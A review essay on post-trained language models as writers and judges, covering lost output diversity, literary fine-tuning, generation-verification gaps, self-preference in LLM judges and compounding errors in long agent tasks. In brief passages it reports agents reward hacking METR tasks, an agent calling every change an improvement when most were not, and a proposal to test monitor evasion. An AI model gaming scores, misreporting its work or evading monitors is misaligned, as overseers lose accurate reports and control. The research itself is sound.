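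| Line | Example answers | Preference training | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity came before preference training, from imitating two teacher models. Preference training therefore can't be the only cause of the collapse, even though human raters are biased toward typical text. The Think and Instruct lines used the same methods in the same order, so the data probably explains why they lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data can slow the loss, but that raising the diversity both lines end with probably requires a change of method.

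The comparison does not fully separate the effects of data and method, because the Instruct line started from the Think model, which had already learned from the two teachers, and nobody reran one line with only the data changed. The Instruct line then regained about 40% of the lost variety, so further training can undo some of the loss.

Losing variety can also be an improvement, because some of the variety comes from wrong answers. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the Think line's total loss on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

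Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can divide the loss in this way. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the final Think and Instruct models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied, so its stories were similar but worded differently. Yet an automated judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety and did no better than it in these comparisons. Going back to the base model would restore variety but probably not produce good fiction.

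Making a model larger does not prevent post-training from reducing the variety of its writing. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label each story's location, genre and six other attributes. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of post-trained models. In the team's own training runs, adding more example answers reduced variety further, as one would expect if the limit is structural.

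To keep a model's writing varied after post-training, Springer and colleagues put a short description of the topic and content in front of each pretraining document, so that the model learned to plan a text before writing it. During post-training, they taught the model to write good answers from such plans, but did not train it on which plans to choose. The plans stayed nearly as varied as the pretraining text, and a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary post-trained model and its base model.

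### The same answers from different models

Different models may respond to the same request with the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They used embeddings to score how similar the answers were. A score of 1 means the same meaning, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

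Comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests is a weak test of sameness, because two descriptions of a phone case share a subject, a length and a purpose however original they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither study collected people's answers to the same requests, so neither shows whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

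The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, they saw two main groups of answers, comparing time to a river or a weaver. They shared answers from 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that about 90% used the river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used various other ideas. These answers are more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the rare ideas matter because a user can try to bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

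In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words, which a program can match exactly without embeddings. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models. The October version put each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models eight times. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

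This study compares the models' answers with an older survey in which American students listed examples of various categories. Among trees, 31% of the students put oak first. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could, which may have affected what they wrote first. They were also a narrow group, and Parikh expects a broader one would have given more varied answers.

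In the census, pretraining seems to supply the favourite answers, and post-training makes the model give them much more often. When Parikh compared only the most popular answers in each category, the base version of a larger Olmo model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories, and training on example answers left that figure unchanged. But the same training raised the share of all the model's answers that matched the most common answer in the census from 23% to 54%, and this share changed little afterwards. "Serendipity" is an exception, because the base model never chose it in 199 attempts, while the next version chose it 14% of the time.

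One-word answers don't measure plot or style, and some models give answers other than the favourites. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, but the later V3.2 did so in only seven categories. Both come from the same base model, so the difference is due to later training.

Skobelev and colleagues compared four small post-trained models with human programmers on thousands of coding problems. The two Gemma models' programs were less varied than the human solutions, as the usual account predicts, but the two Qwen models' programs were more varied. Some of that extra variety may come from mistakes, since the human programs had all been accepted as solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

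Training the models on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. The same happened with opinion surveys, where three of the four models initially gave answers that were too uniform. After training on about 3,000 human answers, all four were typically within 10% of the human level on each of three surveys, although one model became less varied with very little data before it recovered. None of these experiments involved fiction, but they show that training on example answers does not have to reduce variety. The effect depends on how varied the examples are, how many there are and where the model starts.

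### Trained writers against models

Unlike the studies above, Chakrabarty and colleagues had people judge writing on the same task before and after a change in training. Nearly all of their 28 writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts at a leading American writing programme. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They were paid $75 per passage and had no time limit.

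For each author, the writers had 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage, based on a real passage by that author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. Three human passages per author gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one model passage.

For the second part, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's text. They left the passages the test was based on out of the training data. Each copy wrote one passage, and readers compared it with each of the three human imitations of the same author, for 90 pairs in all.

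The 28 writers and the 516 general readers saw the pairs without labels, and no writer judged their own work. For each pair, some readers chose the passage they thought was better written, and others chose the one they thought was closer to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage.

| Readers and question | After prompting | After training on the author's books |
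|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which make the majorities look larger. They divide the odds that a reader chooses the model's passage by the odds that the reader chooses the human one, so a 74% preference for the model becomes (0.74/0.26)², or about 8. The prompting percentages in the table come from reversing this formula. Among trained writers, the odds ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87 for quality and from 0.16 to 8.16 for style. Among general readers, it rose from 1.82 to 5.42 for quality and from 1.06 to 16.65 for style.

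The trained writers' verdict on quality therefore reversed, but their final preference for the model's writing was modest, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports somewhat larger majorities for the same experts, who preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases after prompting and the model's in 62% after the extra training. The figures differ possibly because these count the majority verdict on each pair, while the earlier ones count individual votes.

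That paper's 131 lay judges preferred the models' writing in both conditions. They usually praised passages for being clear and easy to follow, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told the writers which passages were the models', many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing.

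The disagreement between experts and general readers may help explain why preference training leads to prose that experts reject. But the general readers had only a weak preference and barely agreed with one another. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

Training a copy of GPT-4o and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only the raw text. To make a book, someone would still have to plan, select and edit.

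### Why the verdict reversed

The extra training used ordinary next-token prediction, and a few more books' worth of it won over the experts, which suggests that this objective does not make good prose impossible. A more likely explanation is that post-training had given GPT-4o a default style that experts dislike, and that training on novels replaced it. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of those written after the extra training. Before that training, the experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram flagged most strongly. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link before the training and almost none of it afterwards.

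The training may also have worked by teaching the model more about each author. The human writers received 20 excerpts, while the model trained on nearly everything the author had published. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the model on a different good author's books, or by giving the original prompt to a base model, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did neither. They found that authors with more text available showed no larger improvement, which makes it less likely that the prompted models simply lacked information. The two conditions also differed in that the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors.

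Wholesale copying of memorised passages is an unlikely explanation for the preference experiment's result. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no passages copied from the training books, and the models' passages shared little wording with the originals they were based on. A model could still have borrowed short phrases or images, and later work gives some reason for caution about memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), by a team that includes Chakrabarty and Ginsburg, found that further training can make models recall copyrighted novels word for word. On one of its measures, recall of Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* rose more than fivefold in models from three companies, and a GPT model's recall of Yann Martel's *Life of Pi* rose more than tenfold.

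The task also favoured the model because it asked for imitation, which is an exercise for most writers. Their own best work might have looked quite different. The model didn't have to find a new voice, because the prompt named an existing one. The quality comparison also left out the famous authors' original passages, so it does not show that the model can match Atwood or Rushdie. The results are good evidence that a model can write competent literary prose, but much weaker evidence that it can write excellent prose.

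### From passages to books

The biggest limit on the result is that the prompt specified what should happen, so the writers and models chose the words but did not have to invent a plot, decide what to leave unsaid or find an ending. Russell and colleagues found that models differ from published authors in these choices, and editing the sentences hardly changed them. Training on short excerpts could remove clichés from a model's prose without teaching it to build a story. A passage of 450 words is also too short to reveal faults such as a forgotten subplot or a character who changes without reason.

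Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested, which date from 2024, could not keep a long narrative coherent by themselves, though they expect later models to manage it. The stories in *StoryScope* came from newer models and were about ten times as long, and they still had tidy plots and narrators who explained the theme. But nobody had trained those models on fiction, so *StoryScope* cannot show whether suitable training would fix the plots as well as the sentences.

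*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes Pageshift Entertainment's attempt to train a model to write whole books. The team started from a base model because they think assistant training works against fiction. An assistant should be truthful and direct, while a novel may need a lying narrator and a secret that lasts for 300 pages. They took about 6,000 public-domain books and had other models summarise each one by scene, by chapter and as a whole. They then trained their model to reverse the process, going from a short request to a plan for the book, then to plans for each chapter and finally to the original text.

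The resulting 14-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the company's evaluation of writing quality. The other two are general-purpose models from much larger companies, which supports the view that the kind of training matters a great deal for fiction. But the evaluation did not compare the model with novelists, and Zierstek and colleagues still list consistency over a long text as an unsolved problem.

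## Tests of whether models can tell good work from bad

Experts in most fields improve a draft by finding its faults and revising it, as when a novelist rereads a draft, notices a forgotten subplot and finishes it. A model that cannot detect a fault can remove it only by chance, however many drafts it writes. Some researchers therefore test a model's judgment separately from its ability to produce work. They show it a piece of work, ask whether it is correct or which of two versions is better, and compare the model's judgment with a known answer or with experts' choices.

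The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct work and how well it recognises it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds. The gap is factual when a person can't remember a name but can pick it out of a list, computational when checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, and aesthetic when many readers recognise great prose that they could never write. Factual questions and sudokus have right answers, but researchers can only compare a model's judgement of prose with people's opinions.

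### How a checker's mistakes add up

A model can improve its output by writing many drafts and keeping the ones that pass a check, if it recognises good work more reliably than it produces it. Suppose 20% of its drafts are good and the checker passes 90% of the good ones. Out of 100 drafts, 18 good ones pass. If the checker also passes 30% of the 80 bad drafts, 24 bad ones get through, and only 18 of the 42 accepted drafts (43%) are good. If it passes just 1% of the bad drafts, 96% of the accepted drafts are good.

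The false-pass rate matters far more here than the rate at which good drafts pass. If the checker passed every good draft but still passed 30% of the bad ones, the share of good work among accepted drafts would rise only from 43% to 45%. Harder tasks need a stricter checker because fewer drafts are good. If only 2% are good, even a false-pass rate of 1% leaves 35% of the accepted drafts bad.

A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one missed. With two independent checkers that each pass 30% of bad drafts, 69% of the drafts that pass both are good. If the second checker misses the same faults as the first, the figure stays at 43%, the same as with one checker. A model that checks its own drafts risks this, because the mistaken belief that caused a fault can also make the model miss it. A proof checker hardly ever passes a bad proof, so it can pick out one correct proof among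 thousands of failed attempts.

Automated judges of commissioned work are far less strict. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so at most about a third of the projects it passed were acceptable to people.

### Rereading without outside feedback

Early attempts at self-correction had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. In the best-known result against this approach, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models at the time did not improve their answers to reasoning problems by rereading them without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse (recounted in Park and Choi, 2026, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*).

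Rereading its answers can lower a model's score even when the model is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Suppose 70% of its answers are right at first, and it then fixes a fifth of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones. It gains six points and loses seven, because it had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, largely by rewarding answers that pass a test. When a model notices and corrects a mistake in its working and its final answer passes, training reinforces the correction. The outside feedback comes during training, and the model can keep the habit of checking when no test is available. Huang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to these models. It is less clear how far the habit extends to work that no program can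 test, and the evidence from newer models is mixed.

### Recognising and recalling facts

Davidson and colleagues studied how the factual gap arises by teaching models 150 invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact, trained eight open models on them, and repeatedly tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could judge a cure that someone else proposed.

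Recognition always came before recall. For a while, a model could reliably judge a proposed cure but hardly ever name the right one. More repetition usually closed this gap, though it never closed for one of the smallest models. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off.

When a fact changed, the models were worse at recognizing the correct answer than at producing it. After training on sentences that gave a new cure, they named the new cure but confirmed both the new and the old one as correct. Nothing in those sentences indicated that the old cure was wrong, and real updates often leave this out too. A model with this weakness might state the current tax rule when asked, yet approve a draft that relies on last year's.

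The same gap appears in commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage at recognition, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. The model could still help someone choose between two scores. If one were correct, the model would accept only that one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

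These rates depend on how plausible the wrong answers are. In a test on weekly music charts, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. A model's own errors tend to be plausible, so it may catch them less often than errors that researchers insert.

Extra reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to recall or to overall recognition accuracy. Davidson and colleagues still do not consider the gap a fundamental limit, because it closes when a model has seen a fact often enough. Their evidence suggests that it is not a structural limit either, since more of the same training removes it. Facts are the easiest case, however, because ten sentences can teach a model a cure but not what makes a floor plan good.

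### Agents that grade their own progress

An agent on a long task must repeatedly judge whether its last change was an improvement. Park and Choi tested how well an agent can do this when the evidence lies outside its own files. Their agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulation of visitors, which the agent could not access, calculated the number of sign-ups from features of the finished site, such as text length and the number of steps in the form.

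The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. When the agent chose what to keep by its own judgment, it kept every change, and later changes left the site 19% below its best earlier version.

Park and Choi then had a stronger model decide which changes to accept. This judge read the full text of the site, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts. They told it to reject any change that lacked evidence and warned it that decorative additions could put visitors off. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the judge could see from the files whether the agent had succeeded, it made no false acceptances.

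In a third arrangement, the loop kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose, and the agent did better than when it judged its own work. It did almost as well when told only whether each change had passed as when given the full figures (110 against 113 on the study's measure of output). Most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad changes, as expected from the arithmetic of filtering.

This was a small pilot with one agent, and its visitors followed a formula the researchers had chosen. An experienced marketer reading the same pages might also have guessed wrong, but Park and Choi did not test one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of missing information than of poor judgment. Park and Choi conclude that open-ended goals need an evaluator with access to the real world, however good the judge is. That seems right for sign-up figures a judge cannot see. But marketers learn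 to predict such figures from experience, and training might teach a model to do the same.

### Giving a judge the experts' standards

A judge can have all the evidence and still not know what an expert would look for in it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI tries to give an automated judge that knowledge. Senior practitioners evaluate the same model outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. Staff turn the explanations into written standards with rating scales, and a separate group of experts uses the standards to label examples. Engineers then adjust the judge until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible, without changing the standards to suit the judge.

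Their first application was news reporting by AI systems. On neutrality, the judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. A leading model without the standards did substantially worse on every measure of the quality of cited sources, and repeatedly rewriting its prompt did not close the gap.

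Forum AI builds such judges, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison also favoured its judge because the experts had labelled the examples according to the written standards, which the other model was not given. Part of the improvement may therefore come from access to Forum AI's own criteria for a reliable source.

In either case, written guidance supplied what a more capable model alone had not, so this shortfall can be removed. The method works only for standards that experts can put into words. Goldfarb and colleagues use concrete examples in their interviews to draw out reasoning that experts don't normally state, but some of it, like the jeweller's expectation of sound prongs, may stay unstated.

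### Choosing between research proposals

Some of the hardest judgments concern work that nobody has done yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals concerned AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. One was to test whether an AI agent can evade a monitor more easily if the agent observes details such as delays while it works.

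Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. At first, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, the two researchers in the other pair agreed 68% of the time.

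For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, guessing would often score five points above or below 50%, so this is only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Thinking longer raised Fable 5's agreement from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

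Models fail partly because they use the wrong criterion. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, and researchers and models alike had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still appeared to rest on how well they answered it. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs that answered different questions and 60% right overall, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. A model that could not tell the proposals apart would get about nine. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

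Irrelevant details also affected the models' judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Some models did better when shown examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

The test also gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 much chance to think. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. A supervisor about to commit four months of somebody's work would probably read the earlier papers first. *TASTE* therefore compares first impressions, and the gap might be wider or narrower after a day's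 study.

### Whether models favour their own answers

If models prefer their own text to equally good text by others, letting them grade themselves is even riskier. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models and had two other models score them out of ten. They then took pairs of answers scored within a quarter of a point of each other and compared how often each model chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that did not include its answers.

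Several leading models favoured their own answers even though they could easily tell a clearly good answer from a clearly bad one. More capable models were not generally less biased. Having models compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence confuses self-preference with poor judgment. A model that could not solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will sometimes choose its own wrong answer for that reason alone. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only how much more the judge favored its own. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability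 of 35% of being the better choice, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

When Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, weak judging explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant, and the rest still showed some bias. They tested mostly older models, but one pattern fits Yang and colleagues' finding about ability. On a set of everyday requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no excess preference for their own answers. The excess was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion model and 11.9 for the 32-billion model.

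Yang and colleagues used two models to decide which answers were equally good. If a judge prefers its own answer for a real merit that both models missed, the method wrongly counts that preference as bias. When three human experts grouped difficult cases by quality, they agreed with the models' classification about 80% of the time.

Using another company's model as the judge should remove favouritism, but it will not help if the problem is too hard for that model as well. Self-preference matters less when a model chooses among its own drafts, because it applies to all of them. It could still make the model too likely to accept the best draft when none is good.

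### Disagreement among experts

A test of judgment needs an answer key, which for open-ended work is usually other people's opinions. EuroExec's graders often ranked the same answers differently, and so did TASTE's researchers. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort the causes of disagreement in the researchers' recorded discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix. Rereading would not necessarily resolve the 23% in which they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which they weighted or combined importance, novelty and practicality differently.

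Disagreement among researchers also limits how well even a perfect judge could score. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 77% when a is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would match the researchers' labels only about 87% of the time. If the researchers share a mistaken assumption, a model that avoids it is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with them.

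Keeping only the cases on which experts agree makes the answer key more reliable, but it may leave only easy questions. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found this in a pilot with 250 pairs of good and bad examples of design, branding, books and technology. Their three experts agreed on every pair outside visual design, and all five models got all of those pairs right. The better item also came first so often that a program could have scored 95.6% by always choosing the first one, so the researchers randomised the order before testing the models.

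Researchers can test a judgment without relying on opinion by acting on it and measuring the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of human experts, who used 2.3 times as much compute (with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce deception in AI models, which benchmarks can measure, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Agents can still fail when results are measurable, as in Owen and Bye's study, where they fell far short of the human method.

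But these results look much better than TASTE's, probably partly because a model running experiments can see from the results when it has made a bad choice, while a model judging a proposal on paper gets no such feedback. The tasks also differ because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem in advance, so the model didn't have to. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist's published work and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

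## Measurements of how errors build up in long tasks

An agent that misjudges its own work early in a long task may keep building on the mistake. Some researchers plot success rates against task length, which shows how quickly success falls but not why. Others read the records of individual runs, which show where a run went wrong but not whether it would have succeeded without that error. A few experiments change what a model sees partway through a task. These give better evidence about causes, but the tasks so far have been very simple.

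### The argument that errors compound

The best-known argument that long outputs must fail comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who presented it at a New York University debate in March 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on the tokens before it. If each token carries some risk of straying from a correct answer, the total risk grows with the length of the text. When each step succeeds with probability p, all N steps succeed with probability p^N. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at step 69 and below 1% at step 459.

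Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state two assumptions behind this formula: every step has the same chance of success, p, whatever happened before it, and the model never corrects a mistake. They also point out that the formula can support optimism, because an improvement that looks trivial on a short test can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. The chance of completing a task falls to one half after ln 0.5/ln p steps, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles that length from about 69 steps to about 138, and an error rate of 0.1% allows about 693. The maximum length set by compounding errors therefore depends on the model's error rate.

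The assumption that mistakes are permanent cannot hold for everything models write. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 has 17 million lines. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent, fatal error, a proof that long would be flawless about once in 24 million attempts. But a proof checker reports faulty lines, so the writer can fix them. In ordinary prose, many errors, such as an awkward word, don't ruin a report.

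### What recovery changes

The model can be extended to allow for repair. Suppose an agent that is on track goes off track with probability q at each step, and an agent that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, the agent goes off track as often as it returns, so s × q = (1 − s) × r, where s is the share of time on track. This gives s = r/(q + r). With q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the share settles at about 91% and does not keep falling as the task gets longer.

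An agent that starts on track is on track after N steps with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − q − r)^N. In the table, the error rate stays at 1% and only the recovery rate changes.

| Recovery rate per step | On track after 69 steps | On track after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% |

If an agent has error rate q and recovery rate r, its long-run odds of being on track are r to q, so doubling the recovery rate improves those odds as much as halving the error rate. Two agents that make the same number of mistakes can therefore have very different success rates on a long task if they recover at different rates.

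This model assumes that recovery undoes the damage, which isn't always possible. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier may notice at once and still be unable to get the money back. The model also uses one recovery rate for all mistakes, but older mistakes may be harder to repair because more of the work depends on them.

### Time horizons and half-lives

The most widely quoted measurements of long tasks come from METR. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed in half its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve of success against human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times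 less than a person needs.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in METR's figures as of October 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 current tasks take a person eight hours or more, even after METR (2026) doubled the number of these long tasks in January. Metavert adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate because of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring.

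The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks shorter than 39 minutes and 99% only on tasks shorter than two minutes. In Forethought's edition of the essay, Ord reasons that a task may consist of steps, any of which could end the attempt. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord presented the model as a baseline and did not claim that the rate was precisely constant.

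METR's own figures already departed somewhat from a constant failure rate, which implies an 80% horizon about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) called a constant rate "mechanistically implausible", because longer tasks also tend to be harder and a two-day task probably differs in kind from a two-hour one. He fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and k is a shape parameter. A k of 1 gives Ord's half-life, and a k below 1 means the failure rate declines with length. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

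If k = 0.7, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 16% of eight-hour tasks, rather than the 6% expected under a constant hazard rate, but only 77% of half-hour tasks, rather than 84%. Ord accepted this correction to his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success rate against task length cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. With the same constant failure rate on every task, it would complete 50%, 25% and 12.5%, so its failure rate seems to fall steeply. The apparent decline comes only from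 mixing easy and hard tasks, since the rate is constant within each one. Zhao also shows that the same curve is compatible with a failure rate that rises within every task.

Repeated attempts suggest that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, only about 3% of those tasks would have the same result in all six attempts. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At least for that model, chance errors building up at the same rate on every task cannot be the main reason for failure, because something about particular tasks made it fail every time.

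Zhao also used METR's repeated attempts to estimate how the failure rate changes over the course of a task. The estimates showed no evidence that it falls, and for several leading models they suggested that it rises. This interpretation depends on several assumptions. One is that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which cannot be tested with METR's data.

Zhao therefore tested it on chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the last result by one given number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, and 48-step versions that began with the same 24 steps, also eight times each. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 at the long ones. gpt-oss-20b, tested at 48 and 96 steps, got the shared steps right 31.5 percentage points less often in the longer chains.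 The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

The chance of an error on step 10 of these chains depends on how many steps the whole task has, so no single value of p works in p^N. Arithmetic on lists is far from ordinary agent work, but an agent given a longer task also tends to start with a longer brief and more files, so its first steps may be harder too.

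### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

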